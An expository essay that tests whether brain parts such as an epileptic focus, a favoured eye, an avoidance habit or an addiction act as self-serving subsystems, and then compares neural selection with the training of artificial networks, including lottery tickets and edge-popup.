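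Most vivid dreams occur in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, which returns about every 90 minutes in humans. During this stage, cells in the pons, part of the brainstem, send waves of activity through the thalamus to the visual cortex. If these waves are a defence, species whose brains change more easily should spend more of their sleep in REM.

Eagleman and Vaughn tested this prediction on 25 primate species. For most species, they had no direct measurements of how easily the visual cortex changes, so they used the time a young animal takes to move about, to be weaned and to reach adolescence. All three correlated with REM sleep. The table gives the share of the variation in REM sleep that each measure accounts for (r²), and the same figure recalculated from their data without humans.

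| Measure | Number of species | All species | Without humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to locomotion | 18 | 32% | 19% |
| Time to weaning | 25 | 17% | 9% |
| Time to adolescence | 23 | 22% | 10% |

Humans have the most REM sleep of any species in the data and also develop slowly. Without them, none of the three correlations is statistically significant. The analysis also treats species as independent, although close relatives, such as two macaque species, may share both traits because they inherited them from the same ancestor. Slow development is only a rough guide to how easily the visual cortex changes.

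Elephants and aquatic mammals also pose problems, because elephants have at most a few minutes of REM sleep and aquatic mammals seem to have none. Eagleman and Vaughn reply that elephants sleep only about two hours a night and see well in the dark, so their visual cortex rarely lacks input. For aquatic mammals, they suggest that the need to keep moving may have eliminated REM sleep, or that sleeping with half the brain at a time may protect the visual cortex in another way. These explanations are possible, but they came after the observations and still need to be tested.

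Researchers also disagree about the wider theory of REM sleep. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* disputes the common practice of equating REM sleep with dreaming. This objection matters less if the waves of activity protect the cortex whether or not the sleeper dreams. *The Sentinel Sleep Theory* offers the rival explanation that REM sleep reduces an animal's vulnerability during the other stages of sleep. *Locus coeruleus and the defensive activation theory of rapid eye movement sleep* is more favorable to the wider theory and seeks a mechanism in a small brainstem nucleus.

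If five days of darkness in the blindfold experiment did no lasting harm to vision, one night without protection may not be much of a threat. But the participants still slept at night, so the experiment didn't test what happens without REM sleep. Eagleman and Vaughn suggest scanning people whose medication suppresses REM sleep. They note that these patients often have blurred vision, but doctors usually attribute this to dry eyes.

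Even if the theory is right, the defence would serve the animal, which needs to see when it wakes. The waves come from the brainstem through inherited circuits, so the visual cortex is not clearly defending itself. Eagleman and Vaughn predict a return connection through which falling activity in the visual cortex would trigger the waves. The visual cortex would then help protect itself, but with no known harm to the animal.

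The waves evidently don't reserve the visual cortex for sight in people born blind. These people have the same brainstem circuitry as sighted people, but touch and sound excite their visual cortex, and their dreams include touch and sound but no visual images. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* also reports that the primary visual area can be up to 25 percent smaller in blind people.

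### Epileptic seizures that spread and return

An epileptic seizure is a burst of excessively synchronized neural firing. In focal epilepsy, the burst begins in one area, the focus, and can spread as its cells excite their neighbours. Unlike the changes in cortical maps, a seizure plainly harms the person.

The psychologist Graham Goddard discovered in the 1960s that an experimenter can gradually make a brain area prone to seizures, a process called kindling. Goddard and his colleagues sent a weak electric current into a rat's amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, once a day. At first the current had no obvious effect on behaviour, but after about two weeks the same current caused convulsions. In later experiments, some rats eventually had seizures without any stimulation, usually after hundreds of sessions.

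Kindling probably involves the same kinds of change as ordinary learning. Each burst makes many cells fire together, which strengthens the excitatory connections between them. Inhibition may also weaken. As a result, the next burst spreads further.

A simple model shows why small changes can have large effects. Suppose a stimulus makes ten cells fire, and each active cell makes k others fire on average. If k is below 1, the burst dies out after about 10 / (1 − k) cells have fired.

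| k | Cells that fire in total |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 500 |
| 1 or more | The burst keeps going until something else stops it |

If every burst raises k slightly, the early ones make little difference and the later ones cause a seizure.

An epileptic focus passes three of the four tests. Doctors can often locate the same focus over months or years, and it gains influence when neighbouring cells start firing in its rhythm. It also clearly does harm, because removing the area can help. In a Canadian trial published by Samuel Wiebe and colleagues in 2001, 58 percent of patients assigned to surgery for temporal lobe epilepsy were free of seizures that impaired awareness after a year, compared with 8 percent of those assigned to medication.

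The fourth test is the difficult one. Seizures may strengthen the connections that produce more seizures, in which case a seizure focus would last partly because it recruits its neighbours. The focus could also last for another reason, such as a scar or malformation, and each seizure would then be a runaway reaction that does nothing to preserve it. If recruitment maintains the focus, preventing seizures should make it fade.

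Kindled rats don't fit this prediction well, because they remain prone to convulsions after weeks or months of rest. A large trial published by Anthony Marson and colleagues in 2005 also counts against it. The trial assigned people with few or infrequent seizures to start medication immediately or to wait. Immediate treatment reduced seizures in the short term. But between the third and fifth years, 76 percent of those treated immediately and 77 percent of those who waited were free of seizures, so the early seizures had apparently not made the condition more persistent.

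Neither result is decisive. Medication can prevent seizures without stopping all abnormal firing between seizures, and epilepsy has many causes, so recruitment may sustain some foci and not others. For now, there is much stronger evidence that seizures help create a focus in kindled animals than that a focus needs continued seizures in order to persist.

### Focal dystonia

Practice can also do harm by contributing to focal dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily during a particular task. For example, a pianist's fingers may curl up at the keyboard but work normally in other tasks.

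One explanation is that intense practice merges the cortical areas for different fingers, much as joining a monkey's fingers did. In 1996 Nancy Byl, Merzenich and William Jenkins trained monkeys to open and close a hand repeatedly. The monkeys lost fine control of it, and cells in their touch maps came to respond to unusually large areas of skin. But Makin and Krakauer cite more recent scans of professional musicians in which the finger maps looked normal, even in those with dystonia. So merged maps may not cause dystonia in people.

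Even the monkey experiment did not identify a part of the brain that benefited. When two finger areas merge, each loses some of its separate control over movement. Dystonia may be learning that has gone wrong, but a subsystem isn't self-serving just because it causes harm.

### Verdicts on the four tests

The favoured eye and the epileptic focus are the closest examples of a part acting against the whole. In both cases, a recognizable part gains influence in a way that harms the whole, but evidence is missing on why that influence lasts.

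| Case | Same part over time? | Raises its own survival, size or influence? | Cost to the whole? | Persists because of that effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that outlasts its neighbours | Yes | Sometimes, for example by being active | None shown | No |
| Neighbouring skin in the hand map | Roughly, since its place can shift | Yes, when a rival input is lost | None shown | No, the map follows the available input |
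| Touch in the visual cortex | Yes | Yes | None shown, and it may help blind readers | No, the effect faded within a day in blindfolded people |
| Kitten's favoured eye | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the other eye opens | Partly at most |
| Dreaming as a defence of visual cortex | Yes | Doubtful, because the brainstem drives it | None shown | No, it would last because it helps the animal |
| Epileptic focus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not shown |
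| Focal dystonia | Doubtful | None shown | Yes | None shown |

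## Do learned habits or divided brains contain self-serving parts?

Learned habits are easier to test than an epileptic focus or a kitten's favoured eye, because an experimenter can create a habit, block it for a while and see whether it fades.

### Two memory systems in one maze

A rat can find food in a maze by remembering where the food is (place learning) or which way to turn (response learning). In *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine differentially affects expression of place*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats in a cross-shaped maze for 14 days. The rats always started from the same arm, and the food was always in the same place, so both methods worked.

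On days 8 and 16 the researchers started each rat from the opposite arm. A rat that remembered the place still went to the food, while a rat that repeated its usual turn ended up in an empty arm. Three minutes before each test, the researchers injected salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences neurons, into one of two brain regions. These were the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, and the caudate nucleus, which is important for habits.

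| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Place | Usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

With training, the untreated rats moved from place learning to a habit. Silencing the caudate nucleus on day 16 brought the place strategy back, so the rats had kept their memory of the place, at least for a week or so, after it stopped controlling what they did. This result conflicts with Pope's argument that circuits have to stay in use to avoid being pruned.

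*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews several later experiments with similar results. In some of them, silencing the hippocampus even helped rats learn a turn faster, which suggests that the two systems can interfere with each other. Stress also affects which system prevails. Anxious rats rely more on turning, an effect that depends on the amygdala.

The two systems do compete for control of behaviour, but both normally lead the rat to food. A habit becomes a disadvantage when circumstances change. If researchers pair the food with a drug that makes the animal ill, rats with a turning habit are more likely to keep going to it than rats that use place learning, which tend to stop. Even so, the habit has limited control. Goodman describes an experiment in which mice with a well-practised turn kept making it after the food had lost its value, but were less likely to make it when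 they started from the opposite arm.

The turning habit passes the first two tests for a self-serving subsystem and can sometimes pass the third. It fails the fourth because it came to control the rat's behavior by reliably leading to food, and turning right doesn't stop the rat from discovering that the food is now bad. Some other habits do prevent this kind of discovery.

### Avoidance that blocks its own correction

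Someone who is afraid of lifts and always takes the stairs never finds out that the lift is safe. Fear of a harmless thing normally fades when a person meets it repeatedly and nothing bad happens, a process called extinction. Avoiding the thing can prevent extinction, and the remaining fear then gives the person a reason to keep avoiding it.

Animals can keep up an avoidance habit for a very long time. In the 1950s, Richard Solomon and his colleagues trained dogs to avoid a shock by jumping over a barrier when a buzzer sounded. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reports that the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had permanently switched off the shock.

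The best demonstration that avoidance preserves fear comes from an experiment on people. In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) taught volunteers that a signal meant an electric shock was coming and that pressing a button would prevent it. They then kept showing the signal but stopped the shocks. Only one of the two groups could still press the button.

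Finally, both groups saw the signal without the button. The people who had gone without the button no longer expected much of a shock, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, had fallen. Those who had been able to press it still expected a shock and reacted strongly. Lovibond and colleagues call this "protection from extinction".

A simple learning rule shows how it works. Let V be the danger that a person expects, from 0 to 1. After each safe exposure, V moves one fifth of the way to zero:

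new V = V + 0.2 × (0 − V)

If V starts at 0.8, one safe exposure lowers it to 0.64 and a second to 0.51. A person who avoids the exposure learns nothing when no shock comes, because they expected the avoidance to prevent it.

| Occasions | Never avoids | Avoids every second time | Always avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

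All three people began with the same belief and lived in the same safe world. After ten occasions, the person who never avoids has almost lost the fear, while the person who always avoids is as frightened as at the start.

*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* found that a precaution prevented extinction when it ruled out the threat altogether, but described the wider evidence as inconsistent. Van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, suggest that people may credit the precaution for safety they would have had anyway.

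### Does the habit last because it blocks correction?

If avoidance continues only because it keeps the fear from being corrected, the habit should disappear once the fear has been corrected. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, tested this with 20 young adults, who learned to click a red button to cancel a shock whenever a pictured lamp turned blue. The researchers then removed the button and showed the blue lamp 8 or 12 more times without any shocks. Fear rose sharply at first and then died away.

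When the researchers brought the button back, people started clicking it again. They clicked less than before the extinction phase, but still more for the blue lamp than for a yellow one that had never signaled danger. When the researchers removed the button a second time, danger ratings rose again. Correcting the fear had therefore weakened the avoidance without ending it. Similarly, blocking the jump with a sheet of glass did not cure all of Solomon's dogs.

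The response may have become a habit that no longer needed fear. But the participants also had a sensible reason to click. They had learned that the lamp was safe when there was no button, and the button's return might have meant that the shocks were back too. Clicking had no downside, so even a slight doubt justified it.

Whether people keep avoiding a shock depends a good deal on what they lose by avoiding it. Suppose that a shock is as bad as losing 10 points, and that people avoid it whenever 10 × V is more than the points they lose by avoiding it. If they lose nothing, they will still avoid it when V has fallen to 0.09. If they lose 1 point, they will stop avoiding it after ten safe exposures, and if they lose 5 points, after three. If they lose 9 points, they won't avoid it even when V is 0.8, so they will learn that the danger has passed without anyone making them face it.

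*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers, 2024) studied avoidance with a realistic trade-off. Hungry rats could avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform when a tone sounded, but from there they couldn't press the lever that gave them food. Each of these rats had a partner that received the same shocks but couldn't avoid them. After the shocks stopped, the two groups lost their fear at a similar rate, even when the platform was still available. In one experiment, no rat was still persistently avoiding after four days of tones without shocks.

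López-Moraga and colleagues think avoidance may have done no lasting damage because the rats had to step off the platform to get food, which gave them a chance to learn that the tone was harmless. However, their rats had only two days of avoidance training. Other laboratories trained rats for ten days and found that about a quarter kept avoiding. The tone also continued when a rat stepped onto the platform, whereas in many older experiments the animal's response switched off the warning signal, which may itself have been rewarding.

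These findings make it harder for avoidance to pass all four tests at once. The habit can be identified over time, and in Lovibond's experiment it preserved the belief that motivates it, but pressing a button did the volunteers no harm. Avoidance does serious harm in anxiety disorders, where people may give up work or friends. Outside the laboratory, though, it is difficult to show how much avoidance persists because it keeps people from correcting their beliefs. Some patients also have a stronger tendency to fear, whether inborn or acquired, which would sustain avoidance anyway.

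Harmful avoidance passes the fourth test, at least in part, because it blocks correction. The habit doesn't have to aim at its own survival to pass. If two people have the same false fear and only one can avoid the feared thing, that person's fear will last longer because of the avoidance. Of the cases so far, harmful avoidance has the best experimental evidence on this test.

But the surviving unit is a combination of a belief and a response, and none of these experiments shows that a particular circuit sustains itself by outcompeting other circuits. The loop arises because the learner's own choices determine what it gets to learn from, so it doesn't require competition between neurons. The same thing can happen to an artificial agent trained by reward.

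### Addiction

While an avoidance habit keeps a person from information that would weaken it, an addictive habit leads a person to take a drug that strengthens it. Many addictive drugs raise levels of dopamine, one of the brain's reward signals. In Edelman's terms, such a drug activates the value system without providing any benefit.

Drug seeking can continue despite the threat of punishment. In 2004 Louk Vanderschuren and Barry Everitt trained rats to work for cocaine, then played a sound the rats had learned to associate with a shock. Rats with a short history of cocaine use stopped seeking the drug when they heard it, but rats with a long history kept seeking it. Rats that had worked for sugar for a similarly long time still held back.

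In 2018 Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their colleagues got a similar result without any drug. Their mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light, and about 60 percent kept pressing when it also brought a shock. Compared with the mice that gave up, these mice had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps weigh options, to the dorsal striatum, which contains the caudate nucleus. Weakening the connections made persistent mice more likely to stop, and strengthening them made other mice more likely to continue. This is unusually good evidence that an identifiable set of connections sustains a harmful behaviour.

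David Redish proposed in 2004 that drugs have this power because the brain can never learn to expect them fully. With ordinary food, the expected value of an action rises toward the real value and levels off. If the food is worth 1 and learning closes a fifth of the gap each time, the expected value is 0.67 after five meals and 0.99 after twenty. But if a drug always produces a dopamine signal meaning "at least 0.5 better than expected", the expected value keeps rising by at least 0.1 with every dose.

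Later evidence counts against the strict version of this idea. When a light already predicts a reward, animals normally learn little about a tone that comes on with the light, because the reward is no longer a surprise. If cocaine always seemed better than expected, rats would learn about the tone anyway. But Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that rats learned little about the added signal when the reward was cocaine.

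Researchers are also unsure how much addiction depends on habit. In 2018 Bryan Singer, Terry Robinson and colleagues made rats solve a new puzzle every day to get cocaine, so they could not rely on a fixed routine. The rats still developed several signs of addiction. A strong desire for the drug can evidently drive flexible planning as well as automatic behaviour. People may also keep using a drug to relieve withdrawal, or because their alternatives are poor. When Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and the company of another rat, they nearly always chose company, even after long drug use.

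Addiction harms the whole, and seeking the drug strengthens the tendency to seek it. While someone keeps using the drug, the behaviour persists partly because it reinforces itself, so addiction partly passes the fourth test. But craving can also last without further doses. In 2001 Jeffrey Grimm and colleagues found that rats' efforts to obtain a cue linked to cocaine increased during two months without the drug. Lee Robins's study of American soldiers who had become addicted in Vietnam, however, found that only 5 percent relapsed within ten months of coming home. If addiction actively maintained itself, most of them should have found it harder to quit.

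### Anorexia as a goal that captures a brain

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their food so severely that they become dangerously thin, and many fear gaining weight even when they are starving. Some writers on AI alignment have suggested that a goal of thinness forms in the brain and becomes strong enough to override almost everything else. On this view, the goal might even change the brain's reward system, so that food becomes repulsive and eating no longer provides a reward that could correct the behaviour.

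A 2011 analysis by Jon Arcelus and colleagues found that people with anorexia die at nearly six times the expected rate. But about one in five of those deaths was a suicide, which a drive to be thin doesn't by itself explain.

There is some evidence that brain circuits involved in habits play a part in anorexia. In 2015 Karin Foerde, Joanna Steinglass and colleagues scanned 21 women in hospital with anorexia and 21 healthy women as they chose between foods. The dorsal striatum, which is part of these circuits, was more involved in the patients' choices. Among the patients, activity linking this region with the prefrontal cortex was related to how much they ate at a meal the next day. This fits the idea that dieting starts as a deliberate choice and becomes automatic. But the women were already ill, so the difference could be a result of starvation. In 2016 Lauren Godier and colleagues found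 that people with anorexia were no more prone to habits than others on general learning tasks, so any habit may be specific to food.

Starvation itself can produce some of the symptoms. In 1944 and 1945, Ancel Keys and colleagues kept 36 healthy men on a very low diet for about six months. Many became preoccupied with food and developed odd rituals around meals, though they had no wish to be thin. Rats that have a running wheel and can eat for only an hour or so a day often run more and more, eat too little and may starve to death. Rats presumably have no ideal of thinness, so a feedback loop between hunger and activity can be lethal without one.

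Genes also affect the risk of anorexia. In 2019, Hunna Watson and colleagues studied nearly 17,000 people with the disorder and found eight regions of the genome linked to it, along with a genetic overlap with metabolic traits. Some people may therefore find it unusually easy to lose weight and hard to regain it.

Anorexia could still sustain itself in the same way as other avoidance. Someone who never eats a feared food doesn't learn that eating it is bearable, and if starvation makes thinking more rigid, restriction would make further restriction more likely. Relapse is common even after patients regain weight, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The capture also usually isn't permanent. In a long-term study by Kamryn Eddy and colleagues, about 63 percent of patients had recovered after 22 years. Anorexia passes the third test, but it is doubtful that a single identifiable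 part drives it, and the idea that it persists by promoting itself is a plausible guess that hasn't been tested directly.

### Two controllers in a divided brain

The corpus callosum is the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves, or hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere receives most of its visual information from the opposite side of the scene and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. Researchers can therefore test each hemisphere separately by showing a picture on only one side.

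The classic split-brain results suggest two controllers. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient, Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, but he couldn't say why. In another test, Joe couldn't at first name a number, but his left hand pointed up or down to guide his spoken guesses until he got it right. If there were two agents here, they were helping each other. The review also offers another explanation, that a single agent knew the number but had trouble saying it.

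*Split brain* (2017), by Yair Pinto and colleagues, challenged the classic account with extensive tests of two patients. The patients could not compare pictures on the left with pictures on the right. Yet wherever a picture appeared in view, they could report its location and often what it showed, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. The researchers concluded that the operation had split perception without creating two conscious people.

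Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that one hemisphere might be signaling the other, for instance through tiny movements of the face or eyes. Information could also travel through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. De Haan and colleagues, who included researchers from both sides of the debate, agreed that there was not yet enough evidence to determine whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two.

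Tests of new patients have since strengthened the case that a complete cut divides control. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three people whose corpus callosum had been cut completely and a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger and the patient had to indicate the same finger, either on that hand or on the other. TJ, a woman with a complete cut, was right 26 times out of 26 on the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 on the other. BT was right every time in both conditions.

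When the experimenters put an object in TJ's left hand, she said she felt nothing. She also failed to arrange some coloured blocks with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then arranged most of the patterns quickly. Perhaps the speaking hemisphere didn't know what the other could do and guessed at a reason for the failure. This explanation is simpler than the idea that it was making excuses to protect its authority.

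The results don't refute the 2017 study outright. Some tests had only three to five trials, and one of the patients with a complete cut did well on two of the five tests with both hands. The three were also tested between six months and three years after surgery, whereas many patients in earlier studies had had much longer to learn ways around the division. The 2025 work does show that a small remaining connection may be enough to integrate the hemispheres. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that patients with some fibres left also kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres in brain scans. BT was first tested almost six years after his operation, so his brain may have reorganized around the remaining fibres.

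Each hemisphere passes the first test, since anyone can identify it over time. But neither the 2017 nor the 2025 study found that one hemisphere increases its own influence at the patient's expense. The studies examined what information the hemispheres share, and failing to share information is not an attempt to gain power. Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* describes the brain as a machine of conflicting parts, but still calls the hemispheres "agents with the same goals".

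### Alien hand

Alien hand is a rare disorder in which a hand performs purposeful actions the person did not intend. Damage to the corpus callosum can make the two hands work against each other. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* lists the case of a 15-year-old girl whose left hand closed doors as she tried to open them. In some split-brain patients, similar conflicts appear soon after surgery and later fade.

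The review *Alien Hand* explains the callosal form as a possible conflict between two separate units that can each plan and direct movement. In the form that follows frontal lobe damage, by contrast, an area that normally directs the hand to explore nearby objects may no longer be inhibited, so the hand gropes and grasps without a competing plan.

Even when two controllers struggle, neither is self-serving. Suppose one hemisphere tries to open a door and the other tries to close it. The conflict leaves the person worse off, which satisfies the third test. But the hemisphere that wins doesn't gain brain tissue or become more likely to win next time, and it would survive just as well if it lost. The conflict lasts because an injury has cut the connection that coordinated the hands, and it tends to fade if the brain finds another way to coordinate them.

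## How far training resembles selection in the brain

Like a young brain, an artificial network starts with a surplus, since its designers usually give it more weights than the task needs. Training then differs from brain development in several ways.

| | Developing brain | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | Surplus neurons, axon branches and synapses | Surplus weights with random values |
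| Source of new variation | Further growth and spontaneous activity | Very little beyond the random order of the examples |
| What determines success | Mostly local conditions, such as activity or the supply of a trophic factor, and sometimes reward | The effect of each weight on a single loss for the whole network |
| What disappears | Neurons, axon branches and synapses | Nothing, though weights can shrink |
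| Is the loss permanent? | Yes for a dead neuron, but the brain can grow new synapses | No, a weight near zero can grow again |

### Training as selection among random beginnings

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, argue that training is a kind of selection. They regard the random starting weights as an abundant pool of variation. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the rest until the network settles into a stable state. Training involves only one round of selection because it cannot create new variation on top of what the network has already learned.

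They use this to explain why a network often loses an old skill when it learns a new one. Learning the new skill changes weights throughout the network, including those the old skill relied on. A brain can instead grow new connections where it needs them and leave older ones alone.

On this account, training is more like the one-shot version of neural Darwinism than like what happens in a real brain, where connections keep forming and disappearing throughout life.

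Surplus weights may also help for a reason that has little to do with selection among them. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains that they give gradient descent more directions to move in, so it can get off a plateau where a smaller network would be stuck.

### The case that gradient descent instructs

Gradient descent works more by adjusting weights than by selecting among existing ones. It calculates which way each weight should move, and it can produce values that were not present at the start. Suppose a network has one weight of 0.1 and the task requires a weight of 3. Selection can only keep or drop the 0.1, but gradient descent raises it step by step to 3.

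A process that tried random changes and kept the helpful ones would also reach 3, but about half its trials would go the wrong way. The difference grows with the size of the network. With a million weights, one calculation gives a million slopes, while a method that changes one weight at a time measures only one per trial.

Selection and instruction overlap. In Seung's model, synapses vary at random and respond to reward, yet on average their changes follow the gradient. In the evolving circuits that de Vladar and Szathmáry modelled, learning made new variants more likely to lie in the direction of improvement, so the variation was no longer blind. Still, ordinary gradient descent is closer to instruction, because it calculates which way to move each weight before any change has been tested. It remains unclear how much the random starting values of the weights matter.

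### Lottery tickets

The best-known evidence that they do matter comes from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. One of their networks had 266,000 weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. They put it through a cycle:

1. Set the weights at random and keep a record of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that have ended up closest to zero, about a fifth of those remaining.
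4. Return the surviving weights to their original random values, then train again.

After about seven rounds of pruning, 21 percent of the weights were left. This smaller network reached its best point in training 38 percent sooner than the full one. With further pruning, accuracy did not fall back to the full network's level until about 15 rounds, when 3.6 percent of the weights were left. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a "winning ticket" because its connections happened to start with good values.

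To check whether the starting values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the winning ticket's connections but gave them new random values. At 21 percent of the original network's size, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as these copies and was half a percentage point more accurate. The pattern of connections alone therefore doesn't explain its success.

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subset of the weights, which would make it partly a process of selection. They described this as untested, and their experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers themselves deleted the other weights, and they could identify the remaining subset, or ticket, only after gradient descent had trained the whole network. They also had to train the ticket separately before it worked.

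Later studies have found winning tickets in many kinds of network. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the method is very sensitive to training settings and that finding tickets before training remains impractical.

### Learning by deletion alone

A cleaner test of selection would leave every weight at its random value and only choose which ones to keep. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did this with image classifiers, using a method called edge-popup. Each connection has a fixed random weight and an adjustable score. The network uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30 percent, and treats the rest as absent. After each batch of images, every score changes by this rule:

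new score = old score − α × g × z × w

Here w is the fixed weight and z is the output of the unit that sends the signal. The slope g is how fast the loss rises as the receiving unit's input increases, and α sets the step size. Suppose that g is −3, so more input would lower the loss, and that z is 2 and α is 0.1. A connection with a weight of 0.5 adds to the input, so its score rises by 0.3, while one with a weight of −0.5 subtracts from it, so its score falls by 0.3. The rule also updates the scores of deleted connections, so they can return.

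The researchers tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that a network has to sort into categories.

| Network | Weights in use | Did training change the weights? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | Yes | 73.3% |
| Part of a random Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million of 69 million | No | 73.3% |
| Whole Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | Yes | 78.1% |

Choosing among random weights therefore produced a classifier as accurate as a trained one of similar size, though less accurate than the same large network with all its weights trained. Accuracy also depended on how the random weights were drawn. It was 73.3 percent when the weights within a layer all had the same magnitude and differed only in sign, and 68 percent when they were drawn from a bell curve.

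On an easier set of images, Ramanujan and colleagues made the random network wider while keeping the number of surviving weights fixed, and accuracy rose. One would expect this from selection, since a wider network offers more candidates to choose from.

Random weights that are useless individually can add up to a useful one. Suppose a task needs a connection of strength 0.50, and the network has parallel connections with random strengths of 0.71, −0.38, 0.94, 0.17 and −0.62. Keeping the first, second and fourth gives exactly 0.50. Five connections offer 32 possible combinations, and each extra connection doubles that number, so a modest surplus can match the needed strength closely.

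Mathematicians have since proved that this works in general. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), a random network needs to be only twice as deep as the network it is meant to imitate, and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that network's size. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extended the proof to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

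These results show that selecting among a network's weights can be enough to encode a solution, but not that selection alone can find one. Edge-popup uses scores to choose which weights to keep, and it adjusts those scores with gradients, as ordinary training adjusts weights, which is a form of instruction.

### How reliable is the search?

Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, consider it settled that good random subnetworks exist and think the difficulty is finding them. Edge-popup requires choosing in advance what fraction of each layer to keep. When Christopherson and colleagues varied these fractions in a small network that classified pictures of clothing, accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent.

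The solution gives each layer as many dummy scores as real ones and keeps only the top half of the combined list. A dummy in the top half contributes nothing to the network, so the layer becomes sparser when many real connections score below the dummies. The number of surviving connections therefore depends on this competition rather than a fixed quota.

In the main comparison, double-scoring reached 82.7 percent accuracy after deleting 81 percent of the weights, while edge-popup reached 77.7 percent after deleting 90 percent. When double-scoring also deleted 90 percent, its accuracy was 78.0 percent, close to edge-popup's, so its main advantage is reliability. The tests were small, with 5,000 training images and three random starts for each method.

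When Christopherson and colleagues then trained the surviving weights, the double-scored network improved only from 82.5 to 83.4 percent, so selection had already produced most of its final accuracy on this task. But subnetworks chosen by two other methods, which performed near chance before training, also reached more than 83 percent afterwards. Once gradient descent can change the weights, a poor choice of connections may reduce final accuracy very little.

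### Selection without gradients

In *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*, Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025) searched for subnetworks without using gradients. They represented each subnetwork as a string of ones and zeros marking which connections to keep. They then evolved a population of 100 strings, combining the more accurate ones to produce offspring and flipping single digits as random mutations.

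In one run, the network had to tell apart two overlapping rings of points. The best wiring in the first generation was right less than 65 percent of the time, and after 100 generations accuracy had stabilized at about 91 percent. The algorithm examined only a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible wirings of the network's 300 connections. But many of those wirings may work well on such a simple task, so the result doesn't show that evolution can find a rare solution.

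The largest networks performed almost as well as ordinary training on the simpler two-class problem. The smallest, with 80 weights, fell about 9 percentage points short. The method also performed worse as the number of classes grew, at least when it selected for accuracy directly. The method is closer to Darwin's theory than edge-popup is, because the strings meet all three of Maynard Smith's conditions for a unit of evolution.

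In *Unsupervised learning architecture based on neural Darwinism and Hopfield networks recognizes symbols*, Stepanik (2023) built a model directly on Edelman's theory. It contains 49,961 neuronal groups, each a Hopfield network of 16 neurons with random connections of +1 or −1. Its inputs are letters drawn on a four-by-four grid, and each group has one neuron per square. Each group starts from the letter's pattern, and its neurons switch on or off until the group settles.

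A group whose stable pattern already matches the letter needs few or no changes to settle, and in the model this quick settling counts as recognition. The groups that settle fastest pass some of their connection strengths to neighbouring groups, which gradually come to recognize the same letter. A second layer of 250 groups receives connection strengths only from the first. Training increased the number of letters that were stable patterns somewhere in this second layer from two to 24, out of 26.

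The model shows that a varied set of neuronal groups can learn an alphabet that nobody built into it. But it uses about 800,000 neurons and can't recognize rotated or distorted letters. The test was lenient, since a letter counted as learned if just one of the 250 groups held it as a stable pattern. The model also depends on groups passing their connection strengths to others. Edelman's theory doesn't include this transfer, and Stepanik offers no biological mechanism for it.

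### Where the equations meet

Some methods in machine learning follow the same equation as natural selection. The multiplicative weights method gives each of several options a share of the total. After every round, it multiplies each share by a factor that depends on how well the option did, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Suppose two options each have a share of 1/2, and the method doubles only the first share. The shares become 1 and 1/2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3.

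Biologists describe selection among types in a population with the replicator equation:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

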